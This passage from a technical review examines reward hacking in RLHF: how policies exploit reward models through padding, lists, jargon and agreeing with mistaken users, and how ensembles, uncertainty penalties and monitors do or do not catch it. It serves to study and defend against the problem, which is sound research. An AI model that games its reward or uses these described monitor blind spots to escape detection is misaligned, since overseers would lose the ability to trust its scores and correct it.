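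Zhai and colleagues ran the earlier of the two experiments, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as both the policy and the reward-model backbone. The comparisons came from people rather than a gold model. The ensemble with a disagreement penalty led to higher gold scores than ordinary RLHF, as in the experiments with smaller models. But ordinary RLHF used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, so the two setups differed in training method, number of reward models and use of the penalty. The gold model had only 3 billion parameters and may have missed errors that a stronger model would have detected.

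Bukharin and colleagues used a much stronger gold model with 70 billion parameters, and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as the policy and reward models. They tested the mean of an ensemble and the mean minus 0.1, 0.5 or 1 times the standard deviation. The ensembles were baselines for their own method, which trains a single reward model on examples designed to fool it. In three seeds, that method matched or beat both ensembles on gold reward and showed little reward hacking.

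The result doesn't contradict Coste and colleagues, because an ensemble can be better than an ordinary reward model and still lose to a specially trained one. Bukharin and colleagues plot the best and final gold reward for each method, but their discussion compares the ensembles only with their own method, not with a single ordinary reward model, so it doesn't establish how much of the ensembles' earlier advantage remains at this size. They also doubt that penalizing disagreement throughout training is a good idea, because they found that disagreement was nearly unrelated to quality among ordinary responses.

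Overoptimization was also milder than with the smallest reward models. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for 150 steps, three times the number that maximized gold reward, and looked for responses that scored above average on the reward model but far below the initial policy's usual level on the gold model. Only 1.3% of test prompts produced such a serious failure, so an ensemble had less to correct. Most of the other responses were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

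Their own method instead uses disagreement to create training data. They train a separate policy to find responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low, add about 1,000 of these to the preference data as rejected responses, and train a new reward model. They repeat this process once. With human preference data, policies trained against the resulting reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary ones.

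With this approach, a false alarm only adds a poor training example, whereas a disagreement penalty can discourage good responses throughout training. It takes about 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF and the roughly 352 that five reward models would need, excluding the extra scoring. It also can't find a bad response that both reward models rate highly, a limitation it shares with reward-model ensembles.

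## Measurements of uncertainty against the proxy–gold gap

To test whether an uncertainty signal tracks the proxy–gold gap, researchers have to measure both on the same responses while a policy is exploiting the reward model. Gains in gold reward don't show whether the two are related. Few researchers have made these measurements, and the answer depends on how they define the gap and which responses they compare.

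### Putting the scores on one scale

One way to put proxy and gold scores on a common scale is to standardize them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) subtracts from each reward its average under the reference policy, which is the policy before optimization, and divides by its standard deviation there. If $P$ and $G$ are the standardized proxy and gold scores and $r$ is their correlation, then

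$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P-G)^2\big] = 2(1-r).$$

With $r=0.7$, a single response typically has a gap of about 0.77 standard deviations before any optimization, even though the average gap is zero.

A reward model's scores can be offset by a different amount for each prompt, and these offsets look like disagreement even when the ensemble members rank the responses identically. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that they add a separate term to the average disagreement. Standardizing over the whole dataset doesn't remove the offsets, but subtracting each model's average score for the prompt does, as does comparing two responses to the same prompt. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports that the median variance of ten independently trained reward models' scores for preferred responses was above 3.81 in every dataset. It then repeats the measurement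 on the difference between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, where the offsets cancel.

A badly chosen scale can make the gap meaningless. *Pessimism's Paradox* uses accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as the true reward, and divides both rewards by their starting values plus a tiny constant. In one of its three runs the gap swings to about −3 million, probably because the policy solved no problems in the first evaluation. The divisor would then have been about 0.0000001, which turns a later accuracy of 36% into a reward in the millions. The paper describes the correlation between uncertainty and the gap in its three runs only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest", but exact coefficients wouldn't mean much either with a gap on this scale.

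### Signed and absolute gaps

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines both the signed proxy–gold gap and its average absolute size under a policy. The choice between these measures matters because disagreement is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a reward model overrates or underrates a response. If the model overrates about as many responses as it underrates, disagreement could match the size of its errors perfectly and still have no correlation with the signed gap.

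Optimization favours responses that the reward model overrates, so most proxy–gold gaps become positive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, notes that this can happen even if the reward model is accurate on average over the observed comparisons. Researchers therefore need to test a warning signal on responses from optimized policies as well as on held-out comparisons.

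Even a perfect signal correlates only moderately with the errors of single responses. Suppose each error is a Gaussian draw with mean zero and variance $V$, and the signal gives $V$ exactly. The squared error is then $Vz^2$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian draw, and

$$\mathrm{corr}(V,\,Vz^2)=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{3\,\mathrm{Var}(V)+2\,\mathbb{E}[V]^2}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\approx 0.577.$$

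*POETS* (2026), which presents a way to train ensembles of policies, gives this upper limit, but realistic values are lower. The correlation is 0.45 if the standard deviation of $V$ equals its mean, and 0.30 if it is half the mean. Estimating $V$ from five ensemble members adds noise, which reduces the 0.45 to 0.32. A correlation of 0.3 among single responses can therefore come from a good signal.

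In three molecular-design tasks where a fixed scoring function supplied the true reward, *POETS* found correlations of 47%, 50% and 47% between its ensemble's variance and the squared error. These correlations show that uncertainty can rank errors well among candidates that a policy generates. They don't establish the paper's conclusion that the ensemble is close to optimally calibrated, because halving every variance would leave them unchanged. It is unclear whether the result carries over to text, and the rewards in this method are implicit in the policies instead of coming from separate reward models.

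### Checkpoints and individual responses

Averaging over many responses from one training checkpoint removes most of the noise in the errors on individual responses, so correlations across checkpoints tend to be higher than correlations across responses, but they can also be misleading. The following table uses invented numbers for three checkpoints of one training run, with four responses to the same prompt from each.

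| Checkpoint (invented data) | KL in nats | Disagreement on each response | Gap of each response | Mean disagreement | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle | 10 | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 3, 5, 3, 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Late | 30 | 7, 7, 9, 9 | 6, 8, 6, 8 | 8 | 7 |

Across checkpoints, mean disagreement and mean gap both rise with KL and correlate perfectly. If we pool all twelve responses, the correlation is still 0.86. But within each checkpoint the correlation is zero, and responses with more disagreement have the same average gap as those with less.

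These data would suit a monitor, which only has to alert developers when average disagreement has risen too far. They wouldn't suit a penalty on individual responses, which works by changing how often the policy gives one response instead of another. To see why, suppose a penalty of strength $t$ multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{-tu}$, where $u$ is the disagreement about it, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For small $t$, the average gap changes at the rate

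$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\Big|_{t=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(u,\text{gap}),$$

where the covariance covers the current policy's responses to a single prompt. In the invented data it is zero, so a small penalty discourages half the responses without reducing the average gap.

A policy trained with a disagreement penalty may overoptimize while disagreement stays almost flat, as in Coste and colleagues' PPO runs. Disagreement could then still separate better responses from worse ones within a checkpoint, but its average would not reveal the overoptimization.

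To be useful as a penalty, uncertainty has to covary with the proxy–gold gap across responses to the same prompt, because training changes the policy's responses but not its prompts. A signal that mainly separates hard prompts from easy ones can correlate well with the gap overall and still be useless as a penalty. Reward scores have a similar problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites an audit by Landesberg of 5,000 prompts, in which a judge's overall correlation with the labels greatly overstated how well it chose among four responses to the same prompt.

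A high correlation across checkpoints is also easy to obtain, since anything that grows during training will correlate with a growing gap. That includes the number of steps and the KL divergence, which most developers already track. A more demanding test would be whether, among checkpoints with the same KL divergence, those with more uncertainty have larger gaps. None of the studies below reports such a test.

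### A direct comparison with LLaMA reward models

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether uncertainty tracks the proxy–gold gap during PPO. They used two datasets of human preferences, Anthropic HH (about 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). They trained reward models on half of each dataset and took prompts for PPO from the other half.

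The gold models had 13 billion parameters. The one for TL;DR was based on LLaMA and the one for Anthropic HH on Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA. The gold models relabelled the comparisons using Bradley–Terry probabilities, and the researchers randomly mislabelled 30% of pairs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA proxy on these labels. The proxy reached 69% validation accuracy on Anthropic HH and 76% on TL;DR.

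The researchers ran PPO for 1,500 steps against this single proxy, without a KL penalty, to provoke severe overoptimization. Every ten steps, they logged samples from the policy and computed the proxy reward, the gold reward and several uncertainty signals for those samples. The last-layer signal is the square-root expression from their theorem. The other signals in the table measure disagreement among separately trained reward models.

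| Signal | Backbone | Number of reward models | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer | LLaMA, 7 billion | 1 | 7 billion |
| Small ensemble | OpenLLaMA v2, 3 billion | 3 | 9 billion |
| Small ensemble, more members | OpenLLaMA v2, 3 billion | 5 | 15 billion |
| Large ensemble | LLaMA, 7 billion | 3 | 21 billion |

On both datasets, the last-layer signal rose as the gap widened. The three-member 3-billion-parameter ensemble followed the gap less closely, and on TL;DR its disagreement didn't rise steadily with the gap. Using five members didn't fix this.

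Zhang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process fitted to the embeddings of 2,000 training examples. It did about as well as the last-layer signal on Anthropic HH, but on TL;DR its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold rewards were still similar. A monitor based on it could therefore have stopped a training run that was going well.

The paper presents all these relationships as plots, without correlation coefficients, and its discussion doesn't assess how closely the 7B ensemble followed the gap. The plots over time use PPO steps, which are only a rough substitute for KL. The paper also doesn't report a separate correlation among responses from the same checkpoint. The results therefore support using the last-layer signal as a monitor more directly than they support using it as a penalty.

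### Size, number of members and method

The last-layer signal and the ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models use similar numbers of parameters, but they differ in backbone size, number of reward models and method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ensemble did worse because 3-billion-parameter models don't capture preferences well. This is plausible, but the number of reward models or the method could also explain the difference.

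The two three-member ensembles come closer to isolating the effect of backbone size, since both measure disagreement among the same number of members. But their backbones also differ in other ways, because OpenLLaMA is an independent reproduction of LLaMA. Without a stated result for the ensemble of 7-billion-parameter models, we also can't tell how much the larger backbone helped. Only the comparison between three and five 3-billion-parameter models changes a single factor. It suggests that adding members doesn't fix a poor signal, although it covers only two numbers of members.

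The 3-billion-parameter ensembles were also at a disadvantage because they measured disagreement among models that never supplied the reward. PPO optimized the policy against a 7-billion-parameter proxy, so the gap in the plots is that proxy's error. Suppose the policy finds a response that the proxy scores at 3 and all three smaller models correctly score at −1. The smaller models' disagreement is zero, so it doesn't reveal the error, although the four-point difference between their average and the proxy's score would be a clear warning. A fairer test would optimize a policy against the mean of each ensemble and compare the ensemble's disagreement with the gap between that mean and the gold score.

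The experiment gives a developer who already has a 7-billion-parameter reward model good reason to try estimating uncertainty from that model's last layer before adding a separate ensemble of smaller models. It doesn't show that disagreement between ensemble members becomes more informative as the members get larger.

### What AdvPO gains from the signal

Zhang and colleagues then used their signal in a training method called Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO). It imagines an adversary who can change the reward model's last-layer weights from the learned $\hat\phi$ to any $\phi$ that satisfies

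$$(\phi-\hat\phi)^\top M_D\,(\phi-\hat\phi)\le c^2 .$$

The adversary picks the weights under which the policy scores worst relative to a set of reference responses, such as the preferred responses in the dataset. The policy then learns to score well under those weights.

The adversary's problem has an exact solution. Let $v$ be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the reference responses. The worst weights are

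$$\phi_{\text{worst}}=\hat\phi-\frac{c\,M_D^{-1}v}{\sqrt{v^\top M_D^{-1}v}},$$

and they lower the policy's average lead over the references by $c\sqrt{v^\top M_D^{-1}v}$. The penalty is large when the policy has moved away from the references in a direction that the preference data cover poorly.

A per-response penalty would instead compute the square root for each response and then average. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, and their embeddings differ from the reference by $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$. With $c=1$ and the identity matrix as $M_D$, each response has a penalty of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$. AdvPO's penalty is only 1, because the average difference is $(1,0)$. The adversary must use the same weights for both responses, so it can't use the second coordinate to lower both rewards at once.

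Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is never more pessimistic than per-response penalties that use the same uncertainty. Ordinary PPO isn't pessimistic at all, so less pessimism is not an advantage in itself, and their claim that it makes AdvPO more effective has to be supported by experiments.

In the experiments with gold models, PPO overoptimized on both datasets. AdvPO kept the KL divergence small and the gold reward high, and the uncertainty of its responses stayed stable. Unlike ordinary PPO, AdvPO also had access to the preferred response for each prompt as a reference.

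The researchers next trained reward models on the original human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders. If its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people judged the pair and the majority decided. The table gives wins and losses for the method named first, and ties make up most of the remainder.

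| Comparison | Anthropic HH, win / loss | TL;DR, win / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer penalty per response vs. PPO | 33.5% / 27.0% | 50% / 30% |
| Last-layer penalty per response vs. 3-billion ensemble penalty | 39.5% / 31.0% | 64% / 26% |
| AdvPO vs. PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 18% |
| AdvPO vs. PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 39% |
| AdvPO vs. AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

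The results with the per-response penalty are the paper's best evidence that the last-layer signal usefully distinguishes individual responses. The penalty beat PPO by 67 wins to 54 on Anthropic HH, which could easily be chance. Its 50 wins to 30 on TL;DR are more convincing.

Much of AdvPO's lead over PPO on TL;DR comes from the reference summaries. AdvPO beat ordinary PPO by 57 percentage points, but it beat PPO with the same references by only 16. On Anthropic HH, where the references varied in quality, giving them to PPO barely changed AdvPO's lead.

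The researchers also chose final checkpoints differently for the two methods. For PPO, they took the checkpoint with the highest validation reward. The learned reward model probably supplied that reward, in which case this rule favours overoptimized policies. For AdvPO, they looked for a high validation reward without a continuing rise in uncertainty, so they used uncertainty both to adjust rewards and to decide when to stop. Applying the same stopping rule to ordinary PPO would show how useful uncertainty is for monitoring alone.

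### Other measurements during optimization

Later studies add little direct evidence, and there seem to be no published detection rates for large gaps during RLHF. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* describes the use of uncertainty estimates for stable RLHF as still limited in 2026. Some results that look relevant concern a different quantity. For example, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) relates "reward variance" to the later rise in gold reward, but it uses the term for the spread of one reward model's scores over a policy's responses, not for disagreement between reward models.

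In an experiment with a gold model, Bukharin and colleagues found that the correlation between uncertainty and gold score was −0.05 among ordinary responses from the initial policy and −0.70 among responses from a policy trained to find the reward model's weaknesses. They conclude that uncertainty is informative when it is high but hardly separates good from bad responses when it is low, so they have doubts about penalizing it throughout training.

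The −0.70 is probably larger in magnitude than a developer would see in ordinary training, because the adversarial policy was rewarded for disagreement and its responses covered an unusually wide range of uncertainty. It is also unclear what the number measures, because Bukharin and colleagues use the same symbol for the spread between two reward models' scores and for the first score minus a multiple of the second. They tried multiples of 8 to 12 in training, which would make the second quantity mostly a measure of how low the second model's score is.

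They also compared uncertainty with the gold score instead of the gap. The gold score still roughly tracks the gap here, because the target reward model gave similar proxy scores to both sets of responses. A lower gold score therefore means a larger gap.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* tested a disagreement penalty using an answer key instead of a gold model. Five judges scored 32 solutions to each of 120 GSM8K problems. Choosing the solution with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, and penalizing disagreement gave 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Only 3% of the policy's solutions were correct, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

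Developers who want an alarm need detection and false-alarm rates, which a correlation doesn't provide. In Bukharin and colleagues' overtrained policy, 1.3% of test prompts led to a serious failure. If a signal flagged 90% of such failures and 10% of all other responses, only about 11% of the flagged responses would be serious failures. That might be good enough for choosing which responses humans should review, but an automatic penalty would fall mostly on acceptable responses.

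### Errors in the gold model

The measured gap between the proxy and gold models leaves out errors that both share, which distorts tests of uncertainty signals. If a signal correctly flags a response that both models overrate, the test counts the flag as a false alarm.

In the LLaMA experiments, the proxy and both gold models come from the same family, so any error that pretraining gives to LLaMA models in general would be hard to detect. The gold models were also less than twice the proxy's size. A shared error might also have distorted the comparison between signals. If the OpenLLaMA models disagreed about a response that LLaMA models consistently overrate, the plots would show uncertainty without a gap and make the 3-billion-parameter ensemble look worse than it was. The paper does not indicate whether this happened, but rescoring the logged responses with a gold model from an unrelated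 family would help to find out.

A gold model from a different family isn't necessarily more accurate. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* compared two held-out judges from different model families. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On open-ended tasks, where developers most need learned rewards, an uncertainty signal could therefore track the proxy–gold gap under one gold model but not under another.

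Random errors in the gold model weaken every measured correlation with the proxy–gold gap. If the errors are unrelated to everything else and have the same variance as the true gap, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.42. Averaging over many responses from each checkpoint reduces the random errors, but not errors that the gold model repeats across responses.

Researchers can estimate the variance of the proxy's error with two gold models whose errors are independent of each other and of the proxy's. They measure the proxy's error against each gold model and take the covariance of the two results, so the gold models' own errors cancel on average. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* uses this method to derive a guaranteed upper limit on the variance. But on GSM8K, with 80 pairs of solutions, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the median estimate was 0.017. By the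 paper's calculation, a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

Answer keys remove the need for a gold model, but they exist only for tasks with checkable answers and do not detect faults such as padding or flattery. For open-ended responses, researchers could collect new human judgments on a sample from each checkpoint. These judgments would reveal errors that come from the reward models' pretraining, but not biases that the new labellers share with the original labellers.

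## Experiments on whether ensemble members share their mistakes

Disagreement among ensemble members can't reveal errors they share, so its value as a warning depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most thorough test. Unlike Coste and colleagues, they used human labels, pretrained the ensemble members separately, and looked for specific faults that policies had learned to exploit.

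### Three tasks and two evaluators

The first task, TL;DR, was to summarize Reddit posts. The second, Helpfulness, was to continue a dialogue as a useful assistant. The third, XSum/NLI, was to write summaries consistent with the source text. Its reward models learned from labels on single examples instead of comparisons. The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 model for the summaries and a small PaLM 2 model for the dialogues. Every ensemble had five reward models of the same size, either 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters.

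People supplied the preference labels, so there was no gold model whose scores were correct by definition. Eisenstein and colleagues instead used two other models as evaluators. The first was a reward model built on T5-XXL, which is larger than any of the ensemble members. It reached 79.5% accuracy on held-out TL;DR comparisons, while the 3-billion-parameter reward models averaged 71.4%. But it was trained on the same preference data as the members and could share their errors. The second was PaLM 2 Large, which was not trained on those data. The researchers prompted it to choose the better of two responses, sampled eight answers for each order of the responses, and took the majority. This took a lot of compute, so they used it only for policies optimized against the largest reward models.

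### Equal accuracy, different choices

The 25 reward models of each size had similar accuracy on ordinary held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points on any task. Equally accurate models can still make different mistakes. Two models that are each right on 70% of comparisons could agree on all of them or on as few as 40%.

Best-of-2 sampling, where each reward model chooses between two responses from the initial policy, provides the closest thing to a measure of ordinary agreement. On TL;DR and Helpfulness, models with the same pretraining seed made the same choice 86% to 90% of the time, and models with different pretraining seeds did so 78% to 81% of the time. Two models with independent errors that were each right 71% of the time would agree on only 59% of pairs. Even separately pretrained models therefore seem to have much in common, although some of their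 apparent shared errors may be due to wrong human labels.

The reward models diverged more under heavier selection. The table shows results for TL;DR when one reward model picks the best of 64 summaries. "Gain confirmed" is the improvement measured by other reward models, as a share of the improvement measured by the model that picked the summary.

| Size of each model | Gain confirmed, same pretraining | Gain confirmed, different pretraining | Same top summary, same pretraining | Same top summary, different pretraining |
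|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 94% | 80% | 59% | 30% |
| 770 million | 92% | 74% | 55% | 26% |
| 3 billion | 89% | 76% | 43% | 26% |

Scores from models with the same pretraining confirm nearly all of the gain, including a part that scores from separately pretrained models do not confirm. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed would therefore miss many of these errors. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had suspected this in 2022, when they attributed the poor results of their own ensembles to a shared backbone. Even the 76% figure may be too high, because an error that all the models share counts as confirmed gain.

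On both TL;DR and Helpfulness, larger models that differed only in fine-tuning seed agreed less often on the top response. This is the opposite of what the random-feature theory suggests for wider networks. Among separately pretrained models, agreement fell slightly with size on TL;DR but rose slightly on Helpfulness. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra disagreement among larger models indicates actual errors.

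The reward models also disagreed more as reinforcement learning progressed. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt from the TL;DR policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell most under a weak KL penalty and was lower between models with different pretraining.

### What separate pretraining adds

The next table gives the share of prompts for which the T5-XXL evaluator preferred the best-of-n response to one from the initial policy, where n is 64 for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness. Both ensembles use the mean score.

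| Task | Size of each model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

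Ensembles beat single models in every row, and separate pretraining adds another one to four points. In the PaLM 2 results, ensembles also beat single models on both tasks. Separately pretrained ensembles again did better on TL;DR, but on Helpfulness the difference between the two kinds of ensemble wasn't statistically significant.

Averaging the members' scores was usually the best way to combine them, or close to it. Taking the minimum score or subtracting the standard deviation from the mean did slightly better only for the smaller models on TL;DR. Penalizing disagreement added little to plain averaging, as in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n test with 1.3-billion-parameter members.

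Under reinforcement learning, ensembles of separately pretrained reward models generally gave more reward for a given KL divergence. On TL;DR, with 770-million-parameter reward models and the weakest KL penalty, the policy's average reward from the T5-XXL evaluator was 1.43 after training against a single model, 1.56 with an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds and 2.04 with an ensemble of five pretraining seeds. With 3-billion-parameter models, the figures were 1.73, 2.36 and 2.37, so the two mean ensembles were nearly equal. These comparisons use the same penalty coefficient, but KL divergence could differ between policies. In the plots of reward against KL divergence, separately pretrained ensembles achieved similar or higher reward while the policy stayed closer to its starting point.

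Neither kind of ensemble prevented overoptimization when its members were small. With 220-million-parameter reward models on TL;DR, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's reward from −0.40 to −1.78 for a single model and from −0.37 to −0.82 for the ensemble with five pretraining seeds. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimization than evaluation with T5-XXL, with win rates falling at high KL even for 3-billion-parameter reward models. T5-XXL had learned from the same preference data as the reward models, and its scores evidently did not reflect some of the decline.

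On XSum/NLI, ensembles helped only a little and the choice of seed hardly mattered. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the reward models favoured the same simple strategy of writing short summaries, which leave less room for factual errors.

### Faults that survive in the ensemble

To find out what the policies had learned, the researchers compared their outputs with the preference data. They identified five faults that appeared both in policies trained against individual members and in the policy trained against the mean of five separately pretrained models:

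- Helpfulness answers turned into lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data had this format, but the share rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members.
- TL;DR summaries became twice as long.
- TL;DR summaries also copied more, and the longest stretch of text they had in common with the original post doubled.
- XSum/NLI summaries became much shorter.
- XSum/NLI summaries also lost specific details, which the researchers measured by the share of numbers in the text.

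Excessive length is the easiest fault to trace in the TL;DR summaries. Labellers chose summaries that were slightly longer on average than the ones they rejected, perhaps because a longer summary can cover more of the post. Each reward model could therefore lower its training loss by treating length as a sign of quality. The policy then raised its score by writing more, until its summaries were far longer than those in the comparisons. The reward models had all extrapolated in the same direction, from a modest preference for longer summaries to lengths the labellers had never said they liked.

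The reward models' preference for lists is harder to explain, because lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The models may have acquired this preference in pretraining, or lists may tend to occur with some other feature that labellers liked. A developer who only compared how often lists appeared in preferred and rejected answers would have had no warning of this failure.

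### Why agreement gives false assurance

Suppose extra sentences don't improve a summary, but the five reward models in an ensemble add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points to its score for each one. After five extra sentences, the models overrate the summary by 5 points on average, while the standard deviation of their scores is 0.7. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean still leaves the score 4.3 points too high, and even the lowest-scoring model overrates the summary by 4 points. Disagreement grows as the summary gets longer, but a developer who used it to estimate the size of the error would underestimate it by a factor of seven.

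Eisenstein and colleagues explain more generally that ensembles can give good uncertainty estimates near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, where small differences between members change the result. Far from the training data, all members may extend the same trend, so their scores agree even though no data supports them. The researchers expect dropout to have the same weakness, and recommend methods that explicitly account for distance from the preference data. The last-layer signal that Zhang and colleagues tested is one such method.

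### Five smaller models or one larger one

The win rates above also allow a comparison between ensembles and a single larger model, which Coste and colleagues' charts did not settle. Five 770-million-parameter models have 3.85 billion parameters in total, somewhat more than a single 3-billion-parameter model. On TL;DR, the single 3-billion-parameter model wins 85.3% of the time, the ensemble of five separately pretrained models 85.0%, and the ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds 81.4%. On Helpfulness, the figures are 77.9%, 79.2% and 77.6%. A single 770-million-parameter model has a higher win rate than both ensembles of 220-million-parameter models on both tasks, by at least seven percentage points on TL;DR.

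The comparison is closer under reinforcement learning. On TL;DR, the highest reward across the tested penalties was 1.73 with a single 3-billion-parameter model, 2.04 with the mean of five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models, and 1.66 with the mean of five models fine-tuned with different seeds. The corresponding rewards on Helpfulness were 2.32, 2.29 and 2.20.

For a developer who can't repeat pretraining, these results favour the larger model, because it matched or beat the fine-tuning ensemble of similar total size in every case. But Eisenstein and colleagues didn't set out to make this comparison and report no significance tests for it. All the scores also come from T5-XXL, which may share more errors with the largest T5 reward models than with the smaller ones. PaLM 2 was used to score only the 3-billion-parameter reward models, so its scores can't be used to check this.

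The experiment also doesn't show whether larger reward models remove the shared faults, because the analysis of lists, length and missing details covers only 770-million-parameter reward models. Policies could still write too many lists despite the higher win rates at 3 billion parameters.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3-based reward models from the same training pipeline, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. They took questions that each model could answer correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The smaller model favored the wrong suggestion 43% of the time and the larger one 24%. Greater size seems to reduce this fault, but 24% still leaves a policy many errors to exploit. One pair of models also can't establish a trend, and an 8-billion-parameter model from another developer favored the wrong suggestion 58% of the time.

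Reward models from different families may also share faults that come from the preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied four Gemma and Llama reward models of roughly 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. In a sample of that data where only one response in each pair used jargon, labellers chose that response 54.4% of the time. When the researchers rewrote responses to add jargon and little else, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the pairs, mostly because they scored the jargon too highly. These results are averages over the four models, so they don't show whether the largest did better.

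Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples in which the rejected response contained the unwanted feature, then retrained the reward models. This reduced conflicts with human judgment from 39.4% to 32.5% on average across five such features, with the biggest improvements for vagueness and jargon.

### Mixing model families

Reward models inherit some of their preferences from pretraining, which is a reason to build an ensemble from different base-model families. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models tended to favour words about achievement and independence, while Gemma-based models tended to favour words about relationships. When one developer trained a model of each type on the same preference data,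 the Llama model's highest-scoring answer was "Freedom" and the Gemma model's was "Love".

The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. They also found that the gap between the two words generally grew with model size in the instruction-tuned language models from which developers build reward models. An ensemble of five Llama-based reward models would probably share that family's leaning, while disagreement in a mixed ensemble would reveal it. However, the question has no correct answer, so the result shows that the families have different values, not that their errors are less correlated.

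Other faults appear in reward models from different families. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models built on Llama, Qwen and the older DeBERTa. The DeBERTa model favoured long answers, whereas several newer models penalized them, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the usual bias. Averaging such models could cancel part of the error. But all five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it expressed doubt, so an ensemble of them would still reward false confidence. All five also sometimes favoured answers that agreed with mistaken users.

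No published experiment seems to have optimized a policy against a mixed-family ensemble of reward models and measured how strongly their errors correlate. The closest measurements mostly come from language models prompted to act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two trained Qwen judges that differed only in seed, and an average of 0.24 between different models. At those correlations, five members would be equivalent to about 2.0 independent ones if they differed only in seed, and about 2.6 if they were different models.

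More accurate judges can share more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies as between Gemini models. Mislabelled pairs may explain some of this correlation, because a few of them can make up much of the apparent error of judges this accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same relationship between accuracy and shared errors on other tasks.

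Combining strong and weak judges produced more independent errors, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the frontier models and those of the smaller open models. But the weaker judges also made more errors, so when Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier and five open models, the majority was right on 91.5% of comparisons, less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

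Judges from different model families can still make similar errors. In the fact-checking experiment of *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* tested best-of-n sampling with judges from three families and estimates that four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. It can't separate the effect of family, because both of its two-member ensembles contained only DeBERTa models. Even so, in its mathematics test, moving from one judge to five raised the share of selected solutions that were correct by 2.8 percentage points and reduced how much the judges overrated the selected solutions.

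### Mixing datasets and objectives

Members can also differ in their training data. *BaseReward* (2025) describes an ensemble of reward models for text and images. Adding an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on the text data raised average accuracy on text benchmarks from 80.7% to 82.7%. The gain may have come from the new member making different errors or from it being better at text, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which.

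A more radical option is to give members different objectives. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits ensembles of eight reward models so that the share of members preferring a response matches the share of people who do. The members' rankings of new responses differed markedly, and together they matched the split of human votes better than any single model that always chooses one side could. But their disagreement reflects divided opinion rather than a lack of data, so penalizing it would steer the policy away from responses that divide people, even when the reward models have judged those responses correctly.

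## Tests of reward uncertainty on labelled preference data

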